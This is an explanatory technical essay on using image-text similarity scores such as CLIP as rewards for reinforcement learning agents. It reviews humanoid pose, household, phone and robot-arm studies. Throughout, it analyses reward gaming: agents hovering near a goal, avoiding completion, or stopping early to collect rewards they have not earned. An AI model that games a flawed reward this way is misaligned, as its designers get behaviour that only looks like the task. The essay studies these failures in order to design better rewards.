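# Why image-text matching rewards struggle with relational, fine-grained and process-defined goals

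## How an image-text similarity score becomes a reward

An image-text matching reward is a training signal for artificial agents. A person writes a sentence describing what the agent should achieve, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a pair of neural networks scores each camera frame on how well it matches the sentence. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns high scores. Nobody has to express kneeling in joint angles or label thousands of video clips by hand. Results vary a great deal with the goal. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid this way, and it learned to kneel and do the splits but never learned to cross its arms.

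The agent is trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the environment is in some state (the position and speed of every limb, say). The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and the agent has no other information about what its designer wanted. If an unintended behaviour has a higher return than the intended one, an effective training algorithm will tend to find the unintended one.

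### What contrastive training teaches

The scores come from a contrastive encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

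Training runs in batches. The procedure takes N images with their N captions, computes the similarity of all N × N pairings, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairings score higher and the N² − N false ones lower. For image i the penalty is

−log( exp(S_ii) / Σ_k exp(S_ik) ),

where S_ik is the similarity between image i and caption k, divided by a learned scaling constant. A matching term does the same for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so for any one image a training step amounts to this: score the image's own caption above 32,767 others that happen to be in the batch.

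Picking the right caption from a batch is usually easy. Suppose the caption is "the horse is eating the grass". Few other captions in the batch mention a horse, fewer still mention both a horse and grass, and one is very unlikely to read "the grass is eating the horse". A network that registers horse, grass and eating but ignores who eats what will therefore pick the right caption nearly every time. Researchers call such a representation a bag of words. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well models could match images and captions without order information. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image collections and, separately, cut the images into pieces and shuffled those. Most of the four models they tested, including CLIP, became only marginally worse at matching images to captions.

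Longer captions do not solve this problem, because they give the encoder more nouns to match. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Hard Negatives Required* that a short phrase can be the harder test, because many pictures contain a couch and something red, so the encoder has to connect the two to recognize "a red couch".

Captions that would force CLIP to make finer distinctions are rare. *SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted word combinations in ten million web captions. "Bear" and "river" occurred together 219 times, but only 2 of those captions specified whether the bear was inside or outside the river. "Man" and "newspaper" occurred together 333 times, and only 6 of those captions specified whether the man was real or a statue. If a batch of CLIP's size, drawn from those ten million captions, contains one of the two bear captions, the chance that it also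 contains the other is about one in 300. Even then, the pair teaches the distinction only if one bear is in the water and the other is out of it.

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) proves that a text encoder can align perfectly with images under the training objective and still be insensitive to swapping, replacing or adding concepts in the caption. The proof shows that such encoders exist, but it does not establish that CLIP is one of them. A separate line of work, including *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), derives limits on what a single embedding can represent. It seems fair to conclude that contrastive training strongly encourages a model to encode which things are in a picture, but only weakly encourages it to encode how they are arranged. Models probably learn postures and states well when these change the whole picture and captions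 often name them.

### From similarity to reward

The simplest reward is the similarity itself:

R(s) = cos(image embedding of state s, text embedding of the goal prompt),

that is, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Rocamonde and colleagues used this formula in 2023, and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, still gives it as the usual definition.

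In this invented example, embeddings have three coordinates, which stand for "humanoid robot", "kneeling" and "patterned floor". (Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, without such clear meanings.) The goal prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), of length 5. A frame of the robot kneeling on a plain floor has the embedding (4, 3, 0), also of length 5. The dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 + 0·0 = 24, so the reward is 24 / (5·5) = 0.96. A frame of the robot standing, with embedding (1, 0, 0), gets a reward of 3 / (5·1) = 0.6 just because it contains a robot. If the robot kneels where a patterned floor fills most of the picture, the embedding is (12, 9, 20), of length 25, and the reward is 72 / (5·25) = 0.576. The patterned floor is irrelevant to the goal, but it makes the kneeling robot score slightly lower than the standing one.

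Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularisation to remove this kind of interference. The designer writes a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal: here, "a humanoid robot". Scale the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the current frame to length 1 and call them g, b and s. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on L nearest to s. The reward becomes

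R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖².

The parameter α sets the strength. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, and at α = 1 it uses only the frame's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". In the invented example, with b = (1, 0, 0), the reward for kneeling on the patterned floor rises from 0.576 to 0.85 at α = 0.5 and to 0.94 at α = 1, so kneeling again scores higher than standing, which stays at 0.6.

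The line between two sentence embeddings may miss something that matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues tuned α instead of fixing it at 1. They found most intermediate values better than either extreme. Projection can remove irrelevant differences between frames but cannot create relevant ones, so if crossed arms and hanging arms produce nearly the same embedding, they remain nearly the same at every α. Poses that had failed without projection still failed with it.

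A variant of the baseline prompt uses an image instead of a second sentence. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.7 times the similarity between the current frame and the goal prompt, then subtracts 0.3 times the similarity between the current frame and the first frame of the episode. The subtraction pushes the agent away from where it started, but it rewards any visible change, useful or not.

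### Whole reward, bonus or potential

The effect of a flawed score on an agent depends on how the designer uses the score. Rocamonde and colleagues used it as the whole reward, so nothing else in the reward could correct its mistakes. The agent received this reward at every step, and the humanoid's episodes lasted 100 steps, so the best policy was to reach the highest-scoring pose quickly and hold it.

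Other designers add the score as a bonus to an existing task reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that receive +1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise, plus a similarity score for following written instructions. The agent now receives the true reward, but the bonus can outweigh it. Suppose finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while hovering next to the goal adds a bonus of 0.05 per step. Hovering for 100 steps then gives a total of 5 before discounting, so a competent agent will hover rather than finish the task.

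Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying for changes in the score. The designer treats the score as a potential Φ(s), a guess at how close state s is to the goal, and adds to the task reward, for each move from s to s′, the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent loses by retreating whatever shaping reward it gained by approaching. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of terminal states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so even a bad potential can change only how fast the agent learns, not which policies are best.

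Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, compared using a score as a bonus with using it as a potential on simulated robot-arm tasks. They asked a small generative vision-language model, one that reads images and answers in text, which of two frames was nearer to the goal, then fitted a scoring network to its answers instead of using cosine similarity. Adding a learned score of this kind directly to the task reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks (a button, a stove burner and a light switch). Using it as a potential sped up learning on all five. In a door-opening test, they replaced the model with a simulated judge that was always wrong, and the agent still learned the task.

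The guarantee of potential-based shaping is useful only when a task reward already exists. Without one, shaping gives every policy the same return from a given start, so there is nothing to learn. People use similarity scores largely because they have no task reward, and in that case potential-based shaping doesn't help. The guarantee is also easy to lose by accident. Zhang and colleagues call their score a potential, but at every step they add a term that grows as the score nears a completion threshold. An agent that stays still in a high-scoring state keeps collecting this term, as it would an ordinary bonus.

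### What the score has to get right

When the similarity score is the whole reward, it must be higher for goal states than for the other states the agent can reach. An encoder can meet this requirement without understanding the sentence that describes the goal. For example, an encoder that ignores word order can still be used to train a humanoid robot to kneel if kneeling frames score higher than standing, crouching and falling ones. The absolute values hardly matter, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. But the score must depend on more than whether the frame shows a robot, since every frame in the simulator does and the score would be the same everywhere.

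For goals that a state either meets or does not, Rocamonde and colleagues show that the correlation between the CLIP reward and the true reward is proportional to the average score of goal states minus the average score of non-goal states. They take this correlation as a measure of how well CLIP separates the two. The measure is useful, but averages can hide a high-scoring mistake, and an agent in training searches for the maximum score. Suppose the goal pose scores 0.30, nine other poses score 0.20 and a tenth scores 0.31. The goal scores well above the non-goal average of 0.21, but the optimal policy is to adopt the tenth pose. A single non-goal state that outscores the goal is enough to cause this failure, provided the agent can reach it.

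A reward can rank the best states correctly and still fail to train the agent. In a standard task where a car must climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so badly shaped elsewhere that training failed until they rendered the scene with realistic textures. Still, correct ranking seems to be the right goal. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning these models, using the same starting network and data, and found that simple ranking objectives were more accurate and robust than more elaborate ones.

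### Kinds of goal and kinds of error

The difficulty of the ranking depends on how the goal differs from the states most similar to it. An open umbrella looks quite unlike a closed one, so a single picture is enough to tell them apart. A plug pushed fully into its socket is a fine-grained goal, because the completed state differs from an incomplete one only by a small visual detail, in this case a gap of a few millimetres. A plug halfway in is partial progress, a state that resembles the goal or satisfies part of it without completing it.

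Other goals depend on more than which objects are in view. "The fork is to the left of the plate" is a relational goal, because both objects can be present but in the wrong arrangement. "A red cup on a blue saucer" requires attribute binding, which means matching each colour to its object, because "a blue cup on a red saucer" uses the same words. "Three eggs in the pan" requires an exact count. "A desk with no cup on it" is a negated goal, which names the object that should be missing.

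Process-defined goals, such as knocking on a door or rinsing rice before cooking it, depend on motion or the order of steps, so a single frame can't show whether the agent has achieved them. For example, a reward computed from the current frame alone doesn't account for whether the agent rinsed the rice earlier. *RM-VLM* (2026) adds a separate component for such tasks that tracks which steps the agent has completed.

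Huang and colleagues distinguish false positive rewards, which are given for behaviour that does not satisfy the goal, from false negatives, where behaviour that does satisfy it goes unrewarded. A raw cosine similarity gives almost every frame some reward, so the false positives that matter are wrong behaviours that score about as high as the right one, or higher. Their examples are an agent that takes the blue pill when told to take the red one, and an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, which gets its reward once it has the tool. They argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives. A false negative deprives the agent of useful guidance, but a false positive gives the agent in the second example a reason to stop once it has the tool.

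## Humanoid poses and household objects: goals that one picture can show

Body poses suit an image-text score because a single frame shows whether a robot is kneeling, and captions often name the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues released their humanoid experiments in October 2023 and published them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The encoders are now old, but the study is still useful because it varied the pose, rendering, camera and encoder within a single setup.

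### Eight poses

The humanoid is a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the agent moves it by applying torque at the joints. The simulator has a reward for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, but none for kneeling or sitting in the lotus position. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence per pose and kept the first wording they tried. For the reward, they used the plain cosine similarity from ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then publicly available.

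Training lasted 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps. For each pose, the researchers chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One author then watched 100 of its episodes and sorted them by whether the robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least 50 steps.

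| Pose | Goal prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
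| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

The ratings are rough because they came from a single rater, who was also an author, and Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the protocol might be biased. Their written criteria were fairly strict. Kneeling required both knees on the floor and a steady body, and hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms. A different rater might well change the 64%, but it is hard to see how one could turn the zeros into successes.

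Kneeling, the lotus position and the splits each change the outline of the whole body. Two of the prompts also mention meditating or gymnastics, and captions with those words probably accompany pictures of people sitting cross-legged or stretched out. Several words in each of these prompts therefore indicate the same pose, even to an encoder that treats the prompt as a bag of words.

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, tested the same kind of reward with the same encoder on a different simulated humanoid. They also used a different training algorithm and wrote prompts about "a person" instead of a robot. For standing, the agent scored 247 on the simulator's own reward, compared with 288 for an agent trained directly on that reward. For the other poses, they showed a video of each trained agent to 25 paid participants. Most participants accepted the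 lotus position and the splits but rejected kneeling, which had succeeded every time in the original study. The two setups differ too much to say what caused the change. Rocamonde and colleagues had tuned their training settings on kneeling, so their result for that pose may be somewhat too favorable.

### Why three poses failed

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that hands on hips and crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for the encoder to tell them apart. If so, a robot that just stands gets nearly the full reward, so training does little to make it move its arms.

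This can't be the whole explanation, because a robot with raised arms also differs from a standing one only in its arms, and that pose succeeded every time. The difference may be in how much each pose changes the robot's outline. Raised arms stick out above the head. Hands on hips change the outline less, pushing the elbows out and opening a gap on each side of the waist. Crossed arms lie in front of the chest and barely change the outline. The success rates of 100%, 64% and 0% follow that order, though three poses are a small sample.

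Photographs of people with crossed arms are common, so a shortage of captions seems an unlikely cause. A more serious possibility is that the simulated body has trouble crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues did not train an agent on a hand-written reward for the pose, which would have shown whether the body can hold it. Comparing the scores of two manually posed frames, one with the arms crossed and one with them hanging, would test the encoder without any training.

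The robot is clearly able to stand with its hands on its hips, since it held the pose in 64 of 100 episodes. Luo and colleagues also trained their humanoid to do this, using a reward from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They add noise to the camera frame and have the model predict that noise twice, once with the goal text and once without. The reward is larger when the text changes the prediction more, and a second term favours natural-looking frames. With this reward, "standing", "standing with hands above head" and "standing with hands on hips" produced visibly different poses. This shows that a reward from a pretrained image model can separate arm positions, but it isn't a direct comparison with CLIP, which they did not run on the last two prompts.

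The humanoid may have failed to stand on one leg for a different reason. Its feet are round, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that balancing on one of them is very hard or even impossible. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, added proper feet to a version of this humanoid, which they say enable stable standing. That makes the suspicion more plausible, although the original humanoid stood on two legs in every episode. Nobody in these studies trained the one-leg pose with a reward known to be correct, so we can't conclude much about CLIP from its 0% success rate, and the result should not count as evidence that image-text scores fail on fine-grained poses.

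Better prompts and further tuning did not improve the results much on any of the three, and stronger goal-baseline regularisation (α = 0.4 or 0.6) made the results worse.

### Rendering and camera

Some failures come from the picture rather than the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues first tried their method on two small control problems, where they could plot the reward against a single number.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The reward for "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" was highest when the pole was vertical and fell as the pole tilted to either side. Agents trained on this reward succeeded every time at most regularisation strengths. The standard version of CartPole ends an episode when the pole drops. That rule was removed for this test, because under it any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole just to keep the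 episode going.

In MountainCar, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. With the standard rendering, a very plain drawing, the reward for "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" peaked near the summit but was too irregular elsewhere for any agent to learn the task. A high reward at the summit doesn't help an agent that has never reached it, so the reward has to rise along the way. When Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and applied goal-baseline regularisation, the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill, and agents succeeded every time for most regularisation strengths.

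They found the same dependence on the humanoid:

| Textures | Camera | Success rate for kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed, angled slightly down | 100% |

The prompt, the pose and the encoder were the same in all three rows, so an encoder that can recognize kneeling may still fail to do so in an unfamiliar-looking scene. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's training data, which consists largely of photographs. The new colours may also have made the limbs stand out better from the background, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The camera mattered less here, but they report that the original camera, which moves with the robot, can make some of their poses impossible to judge.

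A good camera angle can still hide errors. Cachet and colleagues collected 2.5 million configurations of a humanoid and a cube and searched them for the best match to each of 256 descriptions. When they scored configurations only from the front, the best matches averaged 0.626 from the front but 0.584 from the left. When they averaged the scores from three cameras, the best matches scored 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left. Part of the high score in the first search therefore came from the viewpoint. One configuration chosen for "holding a blue box" looked right from the front, but the side views showed the box well away from the robot. In other chosen configurations, a leg was hidden behind the body or the robot would have fallen over.

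The search involved no reinforcement learning, but a trained agent would have the same incentive. If the robot looks from the front as though it is holding the box, it gets the reward for holding it. Extra cameras help with such errors, but they would presumably help less with crossed arms, which are already visible from the front.

Cachet and colleagues also found that the reward is irregular on the humanoid, as it is in MountainCar. Even with encoders of more than a billion parameters, the score oscillates strongly as the body moves. They trained a small network to imitate the score, and its output was smoother and up to 40,000 times faster to compute. They then used a search to find a high-scoring configuration and a separate policy, trained on plain geometric distance, to move the body there. On 205 of the 256 descriptions, this method achieved a higher return than an agent trained directly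 on the score and tested on descriptions it had not seen. The return was computed from the encoder's score, so it measures how well the method raises that score, not how often the pose was right.

### Encoder size and EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues' most quoted result comes from repeating the kneeling experiment with four encoders of increasing size: RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. The success rate was 0% with the first three and 100% with the largest.

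They also measured each encoder's reward without training an agent, using the EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). This compares two reward functions over a set of states. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as potential-based shaping, and then computes the correlation ρ between what remains. The distance is

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2.

The distance D is 0 when the two rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposed. Here one reward was the CLIP score and the other was a human label, 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. Both depend only on the state the agent arrives in, so the first step in computing D amounts to subtracting each reward's average, and D depends only on the ordinary correlation between score and label.

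The EPIC distance fell steadily as encoder size increased, roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Nothing in this trend indicated a jump from 0% to 100%.

The two results are compatible because correlation is an average over many states, while training optimizes for the state with the highest score. For example, with invented numbers, kneeling might score 0.05 below the best wrong pose with the smallest encoder, 0.03 below it with the second, 0.01 below it with the third and 0.01 above it with the largest. Each larger encoder raises kneeling's relative score by the same 0.02, but the best policy is to adopt the wrong pose under the first three rewards and to kneel only under the fourth.

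The jump between the third encoder and the fourth doesn't seem to come from the 50-step success threshold, since the step counts before the threshold is applied also differ starkly. The threshold could have made gradual progress look like a jump if the third agent had held the pose for, say, 40 steps.

The choice of test states may have made the smaller encoders look better than they were. Rocamonde and colleagues took the states from a training run guided by the largest encoder, ViT-bigG-14. An agent guided by ViT-L-14 would drift toward postures that encoder scores too highly, and these may hardly appear in the test set. A low EPIC distance on one agent's states is therefore weak evidence about a reward used to train another agent. Rocamonde and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the quality of the trained policy depends entirely on this correlation.

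The encoders also differed in more than size. RN50 comes from the original CLIP release, while the other three were trained on the newer and much larger LAION-5B collection, so architecture, data and computing power changed along with the number of parameters. Each encoder had only two training runs, all on one pose. The experiment shows that the best encoder of 2023 could do something the others could not, but not which of its advantages was responsible.

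### Household objects and app screens

Goals that involve objects depend more on nouns. Two months after the humanoid results, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues trained agents on language goals in Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, and on an emulated Android phone (*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, December 2023). A single agent learned many goals, and they tested it on goals held out from training.

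They did not use the raw similarity as the reward. They compared the frame o with the goal l and also with a fixed set of other goals from the same environment, and converted the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(cos(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(o, l′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals l′, including l itself, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends as soon as it receives the 1, so it cannot hover near the goal and collect partial payments. Anything that raises or lowers all the similarities equally, as dim lighting might, cancels out.

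This reward's mistakes depend on the other candidates. In an invented example, the goal is "lift a blue mug" and the frame shows a blue mug standing untouched on a table. The frame's similarity to the goal is 0.29, and its similarities to two unrelated goals, about a green roll and a table lamp, are 0.24 and 0.23. With τ = 0.01, the probability p of the lifting goal is 0.99, so at a threshold of 0.9 the agent is rewarded for a mug it has not lifted. Adding the candidate "go near a blue mug", with a similarity of 0.30, lowers p to 0.27, and the agent gets no reward. Baumli and colleagues drew the other candidates at random from the list of tasks, so it was partly a matter of luck whether a goal had a close rival that could prevent such false rewards.

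Baumli and colleagues describe three families of Playhouse tasks in order of increasing difficulty. "Find" means going as close as possible to a named object, "Lift" means also grabbing and raising it, and "Pick and Place" means putting it near a second object, as in "put a table lamp next to a plane". They plot training curves for the families but do not state a separate accuracy for each, so the size of the gap between finding, lifting and placing is uncertain. Contrastive training would lead one to expect this order. Recognizing the object is nearly enough for finding, because the object fills more of the view as the agent approaches. In lifting, the same object is in view before and after, and only its position changes. Placing is a relational goal, so recognizing both objects is not enough. But the harder families also require more skilled control from the agent, so a lower return on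 them would not by itself prove that the reward is worse.

Across the Playhouse tasks, Baumli and colleagues measured precision (the share of rewarded frames that really showed the goal) and recall (the share of goal frames that earned the reward). Both were low; their plot extends only to about 0.30 for precision and 0.25 for recall. Agents that maximized this reward still improved on the true one, though a gap between the two remained.

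An agent can learn from a reward that is wrong most of the times it fires, probably because goal frames are rare. If 100 of 10,000 frames show the goal, and the reward fires on 18 of those and 42 of the others, its precision is 0.30 and its recall is 0.18. But a goal frame is rewarded 18% of the time and any other frame only 0.4% of the time, so the agent gets about 40 times more reward per frame at the goal than elsewhere. This works as long as the false positives are scattered. If all 42 came from one situation that the agent could bring about at will, it would learn to do that instead. Baumli and colleagues looked for this pattern, in which the CLIP reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and did not see it during their training runs, though longer training might have revealed it.

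On the phone, the goals were to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one of those ten plus fifty less familiar ones. An open app fills the screen, so these goals resemble the whole-body poses. Prompts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", trained significantly better agents than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect that this is because captions tend to describe what a picture shows and are rarely commands.

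MountainCar needed realistic rendering, but the picture does not have to be a photograph. The important thing seems to be whether it resembles anything that people caption. Simulated homes and phone screens are not photographs, but a rendered mug still looks like a mug, and screenshots are common on the web.

### Does a larger encoder solve the problem?

Baumli and colleagues compared four encoders, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger encoders had better precision and recall, and agents trained with them earned more of the true reward. This and the kneeling result support the forecast in both papers that rewards will improve as encoders do, but later evidence is more mixed.

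In Luo and colleagues' experiments, kneeling failed with the same ViT-bigG-14 encoder that had succeeded before, so an encoder large enough for a pose in one setup may not be in another. Adding parameters can also hurt performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) analyses how well size predicts the average score of 30 CLIP models on tasks they were not trained for. The models differ in size but were all trained on the same collection of captioned images, CC12M. Total parameter count accounts for only 34% of the variation in scores. Counting the image and text encoders separately raises this to 64%, and the best formula includes a ceiling and a penalty for pairing encoders of mismatched size. These models were not tested as rewards, and CC12M is small by current standards, but the finding is a reason to doubt that success at kneeling depends on parameter count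 alone.

Scale appears to help in a newer kind of reward, which uses a generative vision-language model instead of a contrastive encoder. *PromptEcho* (2026) trains image generators on such rewards and compares a judge of 32 billion parameters with one of 8 billion. The trained generator's net advantage in head-to-head comparisons was 26.8 percentage points with the larger judge and 18.3 with the smaller. The generator trained with the larger judge also did better on three of four public measures. The result applies only loosely to agents, because the task is drawing pictures rather than controlling a body.

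The kind of goal limited what Cachet and colleagues could do with contrastive encoders. Their five encoders were all large and recent for 2024, and the search found convincing bodies for many of the 256 descriptions. They also wanted to try goals about how several different objects are arranged, but judged that the encoders of the time could not assess such relationships well enough, and left those goals for later models.

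## Drawers, pegs and buttons: telling partial progress from completion

Robot arms mostly work toward goals with a definite end, such as a drawer fully open, a button pressed all the way down, or a peg seated in its hole. Along the way, the arm passes through states that look almost finished and earn almost the full reward, even though a peg that stops three millimetres short is not inserted. Kneeling was easier in this respect, since a robot can kneel a little crookedly and still meet the goal.

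### No score means "done"

Contrastive training teaches a model to rank captions, but it does not set a similarity score at which a description counts as true. Cosine similarity therefore measures how closely an image matches a description, and no particular value indicates that the task is complete.

CLIP's similarity scores also fall in a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to grade image captions and found no negative cosines, with values generally between roughly 0 and 0.4. It multiplied the scores by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1, but this stretches the noise as much as the signal. In a robot task, every frame shows the same arm, table and object, so even the first frames match most of the goal prompt, and the scores probably differ by only a small part of the range.

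A designer can still treat any score above a threshold as success, but the right threshold depends on how the score is computed. Zhang and colleagues' completion bonus switches on gradually around a suggested threshold of 0.7. That value might suit the text-to-text comparison they also describe, but their CLIP-based score is 0.7 times the similarity to the goal prompt, minus a penalty. If similarities stay below 0.4, this score can't exceed 0.28, where the bonus is about 1.5% of its full size. Unless they rescaled the scores or lowered the threshold, even a perfect goal frame would hardly trigger the bonus.

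The level also shifts with the camera and the scene. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, photographed one moment of a grasping task from six angles, and the six scores differed substantially. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, found that pictures of a pushing task scored low against every instruction they tried, including the correct one. A threshold that suits a door task would therefore reject every frame of the pushing task. The scores were probably low because the table was nearly empty, which gave the encoder little to match.

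### What an agent earns by hovering

In an invented peg task with episodes of 100 steps, the arm spends the first 30 steps bringing the peg to the mouth of the hole, and the score rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.27, averaging 0.235. The agent can then hover there at 0.27 or push the peg in and score 0.28. The table gives the undiscounted return under three versions of the reward.

| From step 31 on | Raw score | Score minus 0.30 | Change in score |
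|---|---|---|---|
| Hover until step 100 | 25.95 | −4.05 | 0.07 |
| Complete, and stay until step 100 | 26.65 | −3.35 | 0.08 |
| Complete at step 31, which ends the episode | 7.33 | −1.97 | 0.08 |

The approach contributes 30 × 0.235 = 7.05 in every row of the first column. Hovering adds 70 × 0.27 = 18.90, and completing adds 70 × 0.28 = 19.60. If episodes always last 100 steps, completing returns 0.70 more than hovering, a difference of less than 3%. But if the gripper hides the peg while pushing it in, and the score falls to 0.20 for ten steps, completing returns 7.05 + 2.00 + 16.80 = 25.85. Hovering returns 25.95, so it becomes the better policy.

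The problem is much worse if success ends the episode, as it does in many robot simulators. An agent that succeeds then receives 7.05 plus a single reward of 0.28. Hovering earns more than three times as much, so a well-trained agent will learn to avoid success.

Subtracting a constant from the reward fixes this fault. A constant makes no difference in a fixed-length episode, but here it makes the reward negative at every step, so the agent loses less by finishing early. Ateş and colleagues do something similar by rescaling their scores to lie between −1 and 0. But if dropping the peg also ends the episode, an agent that drops it at step 5 loses only about 0.5, less than the 1.97 it would lose by succeeding.

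Rewarding the change in score avoids both problems. The changes add up to the final score minus the first one, so hovering after arrival adds no reward and ending the episode early doesn't reduce it. However, completing the task still scores only 0.01 higher than stopping short, and a slightly unfavourable shadow in the last frame could make it score lower.

Discounting causes another problem. Suppose again that the score dips to 0.20 while the gripper hides the peg. The agent loses 0.07 at once and gains 0.08 ten steps later. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Ateş and colleagues use, the gain is worth only 0.08 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.048, so the agent gets a higher return by staying where it is. Potential-based shaping removes this distortion by discounting the new score before subtracting the old one. But shaping alone gives every policy the same return, so the agent still needs a true task reward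 that distinguishes a fully inserted peg from a nearly inserted one.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for cases where an agent pursues high intermediate rewards at the expense of the task. It also avoids the trap with shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9 to keep the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive. When reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, that reward is 1 minus the potential of the state before it, because terminal states have a potential of zero. A potential of 1.5 just before the goal would make the reward for the successful step -0.5. In theory this would not change the best policy, but it could easily make an agent that is still learning less likely to finish the task.

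Some designs reward increases without penalizing decreases, so the agent can move the peg back and forth and be rewarded for the same increase each time. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by rewarding only new highs. It compares short clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration, instead of with a sentence. The best-matching demonstration clip shows how far along the robot is. The agent gets a reward of 1 if this estimate exceeds its previous highest value and the match is strong enough, and 0 otherwise. The required strength varies from clip to clip and is based on how well the demonstration matches itself.

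Across nine simulated tasks, this reward trained better agents than a version that used the raw similarity as the reward at every step. Yang and colleagues also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, and the failed attempt received half as much reward. When they removed the requirement for a strong match, the failed attempt received 1.89 times as much as the successful one. A single pair of attempts can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that rewarding changes is not enough if the estimate of progress is wrong.

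### A benchmark of 24 frames

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a CLIP score rises as a task advances. They took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from each of six successful episodes in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Two episodes showed a cabinet drawer opening. The other four showed a four-legged robot walking to a target, a cube being pushed, a peg going into a hole and one cube being stacked on another. The goal prompts described end states, such as "The peg is fully inserted into the hole".

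They used the score described earlier, which subtracts 0.3 times the similarity to the episode's first frame, and computed it with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. Each episode has three forward steps, from one frame to the next, and they counted a step as detected if the score rose by more than 0.001.

| Method | Forward steps detected | Start-to-finish jumps detected | Episodes that rose throughout |
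|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score with first-frame penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Captions, model told the goal | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Captions, model not told the goal | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Captions, only visibly completed actions | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

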